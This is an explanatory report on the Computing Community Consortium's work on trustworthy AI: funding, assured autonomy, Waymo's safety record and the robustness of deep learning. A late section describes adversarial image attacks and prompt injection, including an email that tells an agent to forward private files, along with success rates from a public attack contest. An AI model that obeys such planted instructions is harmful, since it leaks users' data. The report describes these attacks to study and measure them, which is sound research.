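# The Computing Community Consortium on trustworthy and assured AI

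## What the CCC is and how its reports reach research policy

The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) is a committee of computer scientists that sets out long-range priorities for computing research in the United States. It belongs to the Computing Research Association (CRA), whose members are over 270 academic and industrial research organisations in North America (CRA, *CRA Response to the AI Action Plan RFI*, 2025). The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, founded the CCC with the CRA in 2006 and still pays for it. Griffin and Hazenbush announced a two-year award in January 2024 (*CCC Receives $5 Million NSF Award to Continue Catalyzing the Research Community*), and Mackoul announced a renewal that runs to 2030 (*NSF Funds Four More Years of CCC Visioning*, 2026).

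Since 2019 the CCC has returned several times to the questions of when people can justifiably rely on AI systems and who answers when the systems fail. Four terms recur in that work. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by an argument and evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated context. The context matters because evidence that a driverless car stops for pedestrians in dry daylight gives little assurance about the same car in snow. Robustness is continued correct behaviour when inputs differ from those in training, or when an attacker has chosen them. Trustworthiness refers to the properties that justify relying on a system, as distinct from the trust people actually place in it. Accountability means that an identified person or organisation must answer for what a system does.

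Five documents hold most of the CCC's work on these questions:

- August 2019: Gil and Selman's *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, the "AI roadmap".
- 2020: *Assured Autonomy*, a report from a series of workshops on systems that act without direct human control.
- 2020: *Next Wave Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper by Odest Chadwicke Jenkins, Daniel Lopresti and Melanie Mitchell.
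- 2026: a reply to the federal government on the security of AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools with limited human direction.
- August 2026: Burns, Elbaum and colleagues' *Beyond Code*, on software that people write with AI.

### Who chooses the topics, and whose views come out

The main product of the Computing Community Consortium (CCC) is the workshop report. Any computing researcher may propose a "visioning workshop", and the CCC's *Creating Visions for Computing Research* describes the steps. A small group submits a proposal of at most six pages. If the CCC accepts it, the group draws up an invitation list, which a CCC committee must approve. Up to 50 people then meet for two days, and the organisers and CCC staff spend one to five months writing the report. The CCC pays for travel, hotels and food but not salaries.

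White papers serve a similar purpose but don't require a full workshop. The CRA issues a series of short ones, called Quadrennial papers, every four years around the change of US administration. Finally, the CCC replies to federal "requests for information", notices in which an agency asks the public for advice before it settles a plan. The CCC's governing Council and the CRA's government affairs staff write these replies together, and Mackoul calls them one of the most direct routes from researchers to federal policy. *CCC Responds to the Community* includes a reply to a 2023 request from the NSF, which funds the CCC, for advice on a plan for its new technology directorate.

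In December 2019 the CCC's leaders went before a review panel at the National Science Foundation (NSF). The panel's report, *Computing Community Consortium Reverse Site Visit* (2019), describes three ways the CCC's topics arise: "top down" from the leadership, "sideways" between the CCC's internal task forces, and "bottom-up" from researchers at large. The AI roadmap came from the leadership. The leaders also told the panel that they write mainly for researchers and for the government agencies that fund them.

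The Council has a chair, a vice chair and 20 other members, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A CCC subcommittee selects new members after open nominations, and the CRA and the NSF oversee the selection. The NSF funds the CCC through a cooperative agreement, an award that gives the agency a substantial part in the work but not overall control. For example, when the CRA named William Gropp as chair in October 2025, the CCC described the appointment as pending the NSF's approval.

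Formally, a report states the views of its authors. The AI roadmap and *Beyond Code* both carry a notice that their opinions do not necessarily reflect those of the NSF. The word "community" in the roadmap's title refers to consultation, not a vote. The workshops were attended by 91 researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial organisations, more than 500 people came to a public meeting in January 2019, and Gil and Selman released drafts for comment that March and May.

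The topics also change from one series to the next. The Computing Community Consortium's *CCC Quadrennial Papers* lists 18 papers for 2020, and its *Artificial Intelligence Working Group* lists eight of them as AI papers, including *Next Wave*. Gill (2025), in *CRA Releases 2024-2025 Quadrennial Paper Series, Including Many CCC Led Papers*, presented six papers, on software performance, quantum-resistant cryptography, vulnerable populations, cybersecurity, robotics education and American competitiveness. None is about trustworthy AI. Gill promised more papers from the CRA, so the full series may yet cover the subject, but the CCC's own list for 2024–2025 has nothing on it either. The CCC's recent thinking on trustworthy AI is in the two texts from 2026.

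### The AI roadmap and what it asked for

The AI roadmap best shows how a CCC report is meant to influence policy, because it named sums of money and federal agencies acted soon afterwards. The CCC modelled it on its 2009 robotics roadmap, which it credits with helping to launch the federal National Robotics Initiative in 2011. In 2018 the CCC approached the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's scientific society. Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman, who were the society's president and president-elect when the roadmap appeared, ran three workshops between November 2018 and January 2019.

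Gil and Selman noted that most university AI research since the mid-1980s had run on short grants to single laboratories. The field had since become experimental, and experiments now needed large datasets, special computers and teams of engineers, which companies had and mostly kept to themselves. Gil and Selman argued that neither companies nor universities could solve the next generation of problems alone, because companies work on practical, near-term problems while universities ask many of the long-term questions. They concluded that the federal government should build a "National AI Infrastructure", and cited the Human Genome Project ($2.7 billion) and the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory ($1.1 billion) as large public investments that had paid off.

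The infrastructure had four parts. Open platforms would give researchers shared data, software and computing. A series of research competitions would build on one another from year to year. "Mission-driven" laboratories inside working hospitals, homes or schools would each have about 50 permanent AI researchers, 50 visitors, 100 to 200 engineers and technicians, and 100 domain experts and staff. The largest item was a set of National AI Research Centers. Each would support roughly 100 faculty, 50 visiting fellows, 200 AI engineers and 500 students, at around $100 million a year for at least ten years. That comes to a billion dollars per centre. Gil and Selman suggested "fair and trustworthy AI" as one of many themes around which a centre could form. (The roadmap's technical agenda belongs with the question of robustness.)

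The government then funded much smaller institutes than the roadmap had proposed. On 8 October 2019, two months after the roadmap came out, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and four other federal bodies invited bids for AI research institutes. The call, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (National Science Foundation, 2019), offered each institute $16 million to $20 million over four to five years, with a ceiling of $4 million a year. That was at most a twenty-fifth of a roadmap centre's annual budget, and about a fiftieth of its total. In a post on the CCC's blog, *New NSF Solicitation for National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes!*, Wright (2019) called the institutes "considerably less ambitious" than the roadmap's centres and hoped they might be a "down-payment". Later funding has not closed the gap. In a letter to computing researchers that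 refers to the White House AI Action Plan, the NSF announced $100 million for five new and continuing institutes and their coordinating hub, the same amount Gil and Selman wanted for one centre in one year.

The match was closer on substance. "Trustworthy AI" was the first of the call's six themes, and the NSF broke it down into reliable operation, explanations that users can understand, protection of the people whose data trained the system, and freedom from harmful bias. The NSF also wanted any institute on that theme to study governance and ethics alongside the technology.

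The closest equivalent to the roadmap's open platforms is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal scheme that gives researchers access to computing, data and models. The National Science Foundation's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that it has reached more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students across all 50 states since 2024. NAIRR does not provide the decade of salaries and engineers that the centres would have provided.

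### Influence or mere sequence

The 2019 review panel reported that the National Science Foundation (NSF) referred to the roadmap in its call for the institutes, and the Computing Community Consortium (2020) pointed to the citation as a sign of impact. The call's summary, however, does not name the roadmap. In it, the NSF bases the programme on the 2019 update of the federal AI research plan, "informed by visioning activities in the scientific community".

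The roadmap may have shaped that plan, but there was little time for it to do so. The Computing Community Consortium's *White House Releases National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) shows that the update came out in June 2019, when the roadmap was still a draft. Slides that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, EPIC (2020), published from the files of a federal AI commission give 26 October as the deadline for public comments on the plan, about three weeks before the first roadmap workshop. The same slides list Henry Kautz of the NSF, the official who helped the CCC coordinate the roadmap, as a co-chair of the group updating the plan. Ideas could therefore easily have passed between the roadmap and the plan in either direction. Gil and Selman describe the roadmap as consistent with the 2016 federal plan and as an extension of it.

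The NSF supported the roadmap, and one of its division directors helped to organise it, so the NSF's later citation of it in a call for proposals is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. The roadmap probably helped the agency to justify the institutes and perhaps to choose their form, but the NSF might have set them up anyway. The NSF panel, though full of praise, recognised this problem and commended the CCC for hesitating to claim credit for decisions that were "in the zeitgeist".

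The evidence that the CCC's roadmap influenced NAIRR is weaker. Congress created the task force that designed NAIRR in a 2020 statute (NAIRR Task Force, 2023), and the CCC's documented involvement began after that. With AAAI and the CRA's industry committee, it responded to a July 2021 federal request for information. The Computing Community Consortium's *Response to Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* draws openly on the roadmap discussions, but it was one of 84 responses, according to Wright. The task force also invited Ian Foster, a CCC Council member, to speak, but about a different CCC white paper. The link between the roadmap and the statute rests on their resemblance and timing.

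### Researchers recommending money for researchers

Scientists from 41 academic institutions took part in workshops that ended in a request for a billion dollars per university centre. A sceptic will say that academic scientists stood to benefit from this request. The CCC is fairly open about this side of its work. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it says that physics, astronomy and the life sciences have raised their funding by "speaking with one voice", and that its own ultimate interest is "creating funded computing research activities".

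The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) turns away workshop proposals whose main purpose is to win money for the participants, but the same guidance asks proposers to consider what it would take for a federal agency to build a programme around their idea. The rule stops one team from using a workshop to fund itself, but doesn't address the whole field's shared interest in funding. In 2019 the CCC's leaders raised with the review panel the concern that companies might steer workshops to their own benefit. The panel's report has no similar discussion of universities. *Beyond Code* has eight authors, all at universities, and its two named reviewers are academics who also helped to organise a CCC workshop that October.

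The argument for supporting academic research can be right even when it comes from an interested party. It holds that universities do work that firms under market pressure skip. Gil and Selman support it with the history of speech recognition, which took four decades of mostly academic research before it was fit to sell. They also predict that academic AI research will be limited without resources, and that industry's innovations will be limited without answers to foundational questions.

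Seven years later, the first half has held up much better than the second. Burns and colleagues report that companies now control the leading models, the computing and the data, and that each new release includes abilities that university groups had been prototyping. Academia, they warn, "risks being relegated to post-hoc evaluation of commercial artifacts", meaning testing products after companies have built them, auditing them for bias, and repeating industry's findings at a fraction of the scale. This is a judgement from a two-day workshop in February 2026, not a measurement. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, a study that the NSF commissioned, finds that demand for research computing and the cost of hardware are rising faster than public investment. That supports the claim of a shortage, but it does not settle who should get the money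 or for what.

Burns and colleagues want industry and national programmes to pay for academic access to the most powerful computing, so that universities can design new kinds of models instead of only testing existing ones. Their evidence better supports a more modest request for funding for academic testing. They write that universities still lead in safety-related research, and that companies value academic benchmarks because these provide rigorous, independent checks that product teams may face pressure to bypass. Such testing is a concrete example of work the market neglects, yet Burns and colleagues regard it as a demotion. For readers mainly concerned with whether AI systems deserve trust, the need for independent testing is the easiest part of the CCC's case to accept. The claim that universities would also build better systems if they had the computers is much harder to accept.

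## Assurance: the 2019–2020 workshops on autonomous systems

The CCC's fullest treatment of assurance came from three workshops on autonomous systems such as driverless cars. Two federal working groups asked for the workshops, one on robotics and one on computers that control physical equipment. According to slides by Ufuk Topcu, the University of Texas at Austin engineer who led the project, the workshops took place in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2019, in Phoenix in February 2020, and online that July (Topcu, *Assured Autonomy*). Participants discussed the problems first, then research that might solve them, and finally draft findings. The final report, *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), came out in October 2020.

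More than 100 members of the research community contributed to the work, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *Assured Autonomy Workshop Report Released* (2020). The attendance table lists 75 people, including four CCC staff, and the rest probably served on separate expert panels. Many attendees worked for the armed forces, NASA or federal regulators. One came from OpenAI, but none came from Waymo, the Alphabet company whose driverless taxis have since produced the best evidence on the report's claims.

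### Why one check before release is not enough

Topcu and colleagues start their central argument from the premise that an assurance argument "is useful only in its intended context". By context they mean the environment, the assumptions in the reasoning, and the faults and attacks that the engineers considered. They therefore want every assurance argument to state what it does not guarantee and how sensitive it is to a change of context.

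Designers of an airliner or a nuclear plant can tightly restrict its operating environment and leave exceptional situations to trained people. But autonomous systems work in open environments, which have no clear boundary and can change abruptly, and they often work without continuous human oversight. Many also keep learning or receive updates after deployment, so the system in use may differ from the one engineers checked. When a person shares control, the handover between person and system can also cause failures.

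Older tests also give weak evidence about neural networks. *Panel Summaries and Notes* (Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, 2020), from the first workshop, gives the example of "code coverage", the requirement in aviation software standards that tests exercise the program's code. A neural network runs essentially the same code on every input, so a single test case can satisfy the requirement while revealing almost nothing about whether the network classifies inputs correctly.

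Topcu and colleagues conclude that engineers must replace "design, verify, and deploy" with a cycle in which they verify a design provisionally, release it, keep checking its assumptions in use and revise it. The need to replace the old sequence follows from the premises, because a verification result no longer holds once the context changes. The proposed cycle will work only if engineers can notice that change before it causes harm.

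### Turning separate guarantees into one

Verification compares a system with its specification, so engineers first need requirements precise enough to check. Topcu and colleagues regard the lack of such requirements as a significant bottleneck. Traffic law does not provide them, because it relies on the judgement that the authorities presume a licensed 16-year-old has. Requirements also conflict. A car may have to cross a solid line to get past a fallen tree, so designers need to rank the rules by importance, and choosing a ranking is partly an ethical matter.

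Different parts of a system need different evidence. A control module turns a known position and speed into steering and braking. Engineers can often describe it with equations and prove that it behaves safely in every case the equations cover. There is no equation for what a pedestrian looks like, so the evidence for a neural network that recognises pedestrians has to be statistical. Topcu and colleagues want monitors and other barriers around the parts that engineers cannot prove safe, to check their outputs before the rest of the system acts on them.

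The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, had already paid for a demonstration of such a monitor. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a small test aircraft that taxied using a learned component. When the monitor detected an obstacle, the aircraft steered around it. When the camera image became noisy or obscured, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue. Stopping is a good fallback on the ground, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more general weakness, which is that monitors have no record of the true situation during operation to compare with what the system perceives.

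The remaining task is composition, which means combining the guarantees for separate modules into one guarantee for the whole system. An illustration with invented numbers shows what that involves. Suppose engineers have proved that a car's controller keeps a trip safe whenever the trip stays within the stated context and perception is accurate. Any unsafe trip must then have left the context, or stayed within it and suffered a perception error. The chance that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so:

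P(unsafe trip) ≤ P(outside the context) + P(perception error within it)

If one trip in 100 leaves the context and one in 10,000 has a perception error within it, the bound is 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0101. Leaving the context accounts for 99 percent of that. Perfect perception would lower the bound only to 0.0100, while halving the number of trips that leave the context would lower it to 0.0051. The bound is an upper limit, since many trips outside the context will still end safely even though the proof doesn't cover them.

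Finding numbers that fit this addition is difficult. The proof concerns whole trips, while engineers usually test perception image by image. At ten images a second, a 20-minute trip contains 12,000 images. Adding up the risk from each image would guarantee a trip-level error probability of 0.0001 only if the network made no more than about eight errors per billion images. Engineers could test whole trips instead, but they would need about 30,000 in a row without an error to support the figure with 95 percent confidence, and those trips would have to resemble future ones. Alur and colleagues report that this assumption may well fail in practice, and that engineers still have difficulty combining statistical guarantees with reasoning about conventional software.

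An attacker who can choose the inputs can cause a rare error at will. Topcu and colleagues note that attackers can poison the training data or exploit bugs in the image-processing libraries the network uses. A probability of error measured on ordinary trips is of little use for estimating the risk from either attack.

The chance of leaving the context is the hardest number to estimate because it includes conditions that nobody thought to list. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, slowed, and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept it away and that no one was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software might slow a car but not stop it after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road, according to ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*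 (2026).

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude more conditions from the system's "approved scope of operation", according to its recall report, published by the federal car-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). Waymo narrowed the context to fit the software while it worked on a final remedy. This change also suggests that the original scope was wider than the evidence justified. The bound above does not cover that error because it assumes the proof holds within the context.

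A second recall that summer fits the point about ranking requirements. Waymo's cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards.

### The certification dilemma and the driverless taxi

Certification, the formal approval of a system by an authority, faces what Topcu and colleagues call a chicken-or-egg dilemma. Autonomous systems need assurance before anyone can put them into wide use, yet only wide use can supply the last of the evidence that full assurance requires. They hoped that regulators could break the circle through "calculated risk-taking". In the United States of 2020, carmakers certified their own vehicles, and regulators looked into computer faults mainly after something had gone wrong.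 (The report's questions about liability belong with accountability.)

Waymo got around the dilemma by expanding in stages. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a limited service in Austin in 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's crash record with that of human drivers in the same places. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. About half of all crashes go unreported, so the researchers counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower.

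Waymo's own figures cover a much longer distance, 271 million miles, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, a reduction of 82 percent, and 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, a reduction of 95 percent. The close match with the IIHS on injury crashes is reassuring, though both calculations rely on mileage that Waymo supplies. The figure for serious crashes is less certain because it implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and a few more would change the percentage noticeably.

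The results also vary by place, which fits the argument about context. The IIHS found a crash rate 76 percent below the human one in Phoenix, 71 percent below in Los Angeles and 35 percent below in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 percent above the human one, but the sample was small. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. A good record in Phoenix is therefore some evidence of how the cars will perform in another city, but it doesn't replace checking their performance there.

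Experts never agreed on a standard for whether this is safe enough. At the first workshop Todd Humphreys, also of the University of Texas at Austin, listed opinions on how many times more reliable than a human driver a driverless car should be. Humphrey and colleagues record Elon Musk's answer as twice, Ford's as 100 times and Intel's as 1,000 times. Humphreys himself put it between 100 and 1,000. The IIHS results work out to about three times fewer crashes and five times fewer injury crashes, and Waymo's figure works out to 20 times fewer serious crashes. Waymo has expanded even though it has met only the most lenient of these standards.

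The leading finding of Topcu and colleagues is that "no good can come from autonomy without proper assurance". If proper assurance means a single guarantee for the whole system, the finding is wrong, because driverless taxis have very probably prevented hundreds of injuries and engineers still do not know how to construct such a guarantee for them. If it means justified confidence of any kind, Waymo is not a counterexample, because the company formally reviews its system's safety against published criteria before deployment (Waymo, 2026). But a regulator could not use that version of the finding to decide how much assurance is enough. Topcu and colleagues' explanation of the finding is more careful and easier to defend. They say that a lack of assurance can raise costs, delay adoption or end in catastrophe, and so cancel the benefits of autonomy.

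The headline also leaves out a risk that one of the workshop's panels had raised. Humphrey and colleagues wrote that keeping autonomous systems out of use can be dangerous too, and cited an estimate of 210,000 to 440,000 deaths a year from preventable medical errors. The estimate doesn't measure how many lives autonomy would save, but it shows why a rule of "no assurance, no deployment" needs a comparison with what people do now.

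Staged deployment produces evidence only if somebody collects it, and the IIHS found the federal system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Cruise, another driverless-car company, had 50 crashes serious enough to count in the study, but the researchers could not calculate a crash rate without its mileage. Requiring companies to report miles would be an easy improvement.

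Staging also needs many trials in which failure is tolerable. A taxi company can run such trials, but a space agency often cannot. Topcu and colleagues discuss a proposed lander for Europa, a moon of Jupiter, which would have about 20 days to dig, take samples and analyse them before it stopped working. The lander could not first be tested on Europa at a smaller scale, so assurance would have to come almost entirely from analysis and simulation.

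### Training and the network of institutes

People who can do this kind of work appear to be scarce. Topcu and colleagues cite a survey on education in aerospace autonomy that Missy Cummings, one of the workshop organisers, co-wrote. It drew 132 responses, split about evenly among universities, industry and government. Between 80 and 90 percent of the industry and government respondents saw an urgent need for graduates trained in autonomy, but only about 30 percent were confident that new hires were prepared. Academics ranked machine learning as the most important subject, while employers prioritised safety, cybersecurity, system integration and certification.

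By those numbers, the confident employers were about 25 people in one industry, so the 30 percent is a rough figure. The difference in priorities is more useful. The employers' list nearly matches what assurance requires, which suggests that universities were training people to build learning systems faster than they were training people to check them.

The report's main recommendation was a "network of institutes on autonomy". Research funders would coordinate the network, which would bring in disciplines that engineers usually treat as peripheral, strengthen ties between universities, companies and agencies, and give the public and policymakers objective information. Topcu and colleagues asked the CRA and the federal computing research programme to set up a working group to plan the network and argue for it. Unlike the AI roadmap, the report gave no budget.

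It is unclear whether anyone built the network. In slides he made after the report was published, Topcu still presents it as a recommendation. His suggested next steps are grassroots advocacy and, with a question mark, including assured autonomy in the next round of the National Robotics Initiative. The network was meant to coordinate individual centres such as Johns Hopkins University's Institute for Assured Autonomy, which already existed and sent two people to the workshops.

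### The research programmes before and after

Topcu and colleagues justified the network partly with the false claim that there was "no national research program searching for answers". DARPA had announced its Assured Autonomy programme in August 2017, according to the project page of Vardhan, a researcher who worked on it. The taxiing aircraft was one of the programme's results. The workshop's organisers had reason to know about the programme, since the notes from their first meeting mention it by name.

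DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* sets the goal of "continual assurance", which engineers provide provisionally at design time and then monitor and update as the system and its environment change. The CCC report's main recommendation, made three years after DARPA announced the programme, was nearly the same cycle.

By January 2020 the programme had finished an 18-month first phase. Besides the aircraft, DARPA describes an army vehicle that used a mathematically verified method to tell ground from obstacles in its laser scans. A monitor measured how far the vehicle strayed from its mathematical model. An undersea vehicle inspected equipment on the seabed without a map of the site. The programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, said that important work remained before the technology could be deployed, including better coverage of hazards and more robustness to changes in the environment.

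A narrower version of the report's claim is better supported. DARPA gave priority to military vehicles and engineering methods, and its programme was no substitute for civilian research that combined engineering with law, ethics and the study of how people work with machines.

The NSF later funded civilian research on the engineering side. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), now archived, invited proposals in two rounds, due in May 2023 and January 2024. In the first round, the NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. A Princeton team set out to build a supervisor that watches a robot's actions and intervenes when necessary. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to test driverless-car software in rare but realistic scenarios and then repair the failures. A team from Pennsylvania and Berkeley aimed to feed information that monitors collect in operation back into design.

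These projects closely match the CCC's technical programme, but that does not show that the report caused them. The NSF ran the scheme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for it as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, whereas the CCC started from a concern with vehicles and robots. In its summary of the scheme, the NSF points to the growing size and abilities of AI systems and does not mention the workshops. It also concedes that proving a learned component safe for all possible inputs "may be difficult, if not impossible".

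In February 2025 the funded investigators met other AI researchers at the University of Pennsylvania to review progress. Alur and colleagues, who wrote up the meeting, report a consensus that safety depends on context, as the CCC had argued in 2020. They found that formal proof works for limited properties, such as showing that small changes to an input don't change a network's output, and for the small networks in a standard test case on drone collision avoidance. It scales badly to larger systems. Statistical methods scale better but can miss rare events. Some participants also worried that designing for an exaggerated worst case could make a system so cautious that it became less safe.

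This is the considered opinion of specialists, many of whom the programme paid, and they too recommend more public money for academic safety research. But researchers elsewhere have reached a similar view. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) conclude that AI-based systems still lack the level of assurance available for conventional safety-critical systems, and that some uncertainty will remain however good the methods become. They propose causal models of the system and its surroundings to help engineers judge whether their list of safety requirements is complete.

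## Robustness: whether trustworthy AI needs methods beyond deep learning

The workshops on assured autonomy mostly accepted neural networks as they were and looked for ways to check and contain them. *Next Wave Artificial Intelligence* (Jenkins, Lopresti and Mitchell, 2020), a shorter and more radical paper that the CCC published in the same year, argued that the methods behind the networks had to change. The paper addressed deep learning, in which engineers adjust the internal numbers of a many-layered network until its outputs fit a large set of examples.

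They argue that deep learning depends on hand-labelled examples and produces systems that learn correlations rather than causes, lack common sense, and are brittle in ways attackers can exploit. They conclude that trustworthy AI needs "radically new ideas" and that the federal government should pay for them. Many of these ideas would combine learning with symbolic AI, the older tradition in which programmers write knowledge as explicit logical rules. Researchers now call this combination neuro-symbolic.

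The paper is a short overview with no experiments, so support for its premises has to come from elsewhere. Readers can test them against six years of later results.

### Labelled data

In supervised learning, every training example is labelled with the answer the network should give. To teach a network to recognise dogs, people look through thousands of photographs and mark the ones that show a dog. Jenkins and colleagues objected that labelling often takes a prohibitive amount of work, and that labels contain errors and biases.

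This premise has held up worst, because large language models now get most of their training from self-supervised learning, in which the correct answers come from the data itself. Engineers hide the next word of a text, have the network predict it, and compare the prediction with the actual word. People still write and rate example answers at later stages, but most of the text needs no human labels.

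Jenkins and colleagues had listed self-supervised learning among the methods that deserved more research, so they correctly identified the solution. But it led to more deep learning, on a far larger scale. Their other complaint, about the computing and electricity that deep learning consumes, is stronger now than in 2020.

### Brittleness and attackers

Brittleness is a lack of robustness. For example, a network trained only on images of cows in fields may rely partly on the grass and fail to recognize a cow on a beach. In the AI roadmap, Gil and Selman reported that slight changes in the size or lighting of an image rapidly reduced such networks' accuracy.

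An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered to cause a particular mistake, often so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Such small changes can work because their effects add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each number by either +1 or −1 and adds them up. If each number randomly goes up or down by one, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about 388, the square root of 150,528. An attacker who knows the signs can make all the changes push the total the same way, moving it by 150,528. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker with access to their internals can calculate which way to change each pixel.

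Current models still have this weakness. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes attacks that make a model "see" something the attacker chose by changing pixel brightness by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) presents a less demanding attack, which needs only the part of the model that turns images into numbers.

Language models have a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. For example, an agent summarising someone's email might read a message that tells it to forward their private files. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude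 Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attackers can make up for a 0.5 percent success rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and some of the contest's attack strategies worked across 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on several families of models.

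Newer models seem to be improving gradually. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than its predecessor's on every prompt-injection test. But developers evidently don't consider the problem solved. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists contest rounds up to August 2026 and a new public bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use.

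The premise that deep learning is brittle has held up better than the others. Jenkins and colleagues went further and wrote that such limitations had kept autonomous vehicles from being trustworthy enough for wide deployment. Companies have since put brittle systems to good use in driverless taxis by carefully restricting the context in which the taxis operate.

### Causes and common sense

A model trained on hospital records may learn that patients on oxygen die more often than others. The pattern is real and helps predict deaths, because doctors give oxygen to the sickest people. But anyone who mistook the correlation for causation would conclude that doctors should stop giving oxygen. A causal model represents what would happen if somebody acted differently.

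Jenkins and colleagues thought that young children learn causal models of this kind, starting from a little "core knowledge" about the world, and that this is central to common sense. They wrote that machines able to beat the best chess and Go players still lacked the common sense of a toddler.

The ARC-AGI tests, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, come close to testing this claim. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the games draw only on core knowledge. In March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent.

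OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 by September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest reasoning setting, it also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2, scored 100 percent in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Progress on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test, was nearly as fast. In December 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6 percent on it, and GPT-6.2 later scored 95.8 percent.

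Astra scored 99.9 percent when the test software preserved its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, but at most 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only its own written notes. Even the lower score would have been far out of reach in March.

Astra's notes are also relevant to the argument for symbolic methods. In them, the model turned the games into compact, code-like rules about where objects were and what each action did. When testers let it run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game and a tool that compared its predictions with what had happened. A neural network thus produced symbolic models as it played, without a separate symbolic component. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had met the standard for building causal models of the games.

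The games are much simpler than the world. Their rules are fixed, the same action always has the same effect in the same situation, and players can experiment freely, whereas a hospital can't withhold oxygen to see what happens. Gil and Selman noted that randomised trials are the best-understood way to establish causes, and that feedback loops make causes particularly hard to find. If the hospital's records omit how sick each patient was, no learning method can recover the effect of oxygen from those records alone. A symbolic method would face the same problem, because the evidence is missing.

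### Systems that measure their own uncertainty

Gil and Selman took a different approach to brittleness. Under the heading "self-aware learning", they called for AI systems that could recognise their own limits. Each system would have a "competence model" describing the conditions under which it is accurate, much as an assurance argument states the context in which it applies.

Robustness includes well-calibrated confidence. Suppose a system makes 100 diagnoses and gives each a 90 percent chance of being right. If about 90 are right, its confidence is well calibrated. If the hospital that trained the system lends it to a veterans' hospital with different patients, perhaps only 70 of 100 diagnoses will be right, while the system still reports 90 percent confidence. Gil and Selman call such a change "data shift". An extreme case is a patient with a disease that never appeared in the training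 data.

They also wanted systems to distinguish uncertainty that more data would reduce from uncertainty that it wouldn't. For example, tossing a coin more times helps show whether it is fair, but doesn't help predict the next toss of a fair coin.

The roadmap proposed several defences. Engineers could build in a margin of safety, as they do for bridges. The system could monitor its inputs for signs that its training no longer applied, then adapt. It could also report its uncertainty, so that a person knew when to take over.

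Gil and Selman set ambitious milestones. They wanted methods for measuring uncertainty under basic kinds of data shift by 2024 and under all kinds by 2029. They also wanted every AI system to maintain a model of its own competence by 2040. Statisticians can now handle some simple cases, such as a known change in the mix of patients when the right diagnosis for each patient stays the same. But the 2029 milestone is impossible if "all" is taken literally. When both the inputs and the right answers can change in any way, past data puts no limit on future errors. Researchers have to assume that something stays the same, and it is difficult to know whether it has.

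### From brittleness to new methods

Brittleness is the best remaining reason to look beyond deep learning, but it doesn't by itself justify symbolic methods. Although Jenkins and colleagues credited traditional symbolic AI with robustness, the rule-based "expert systems" of the 1980s were notorious for failing on cases their programmers hadn't foreseen.

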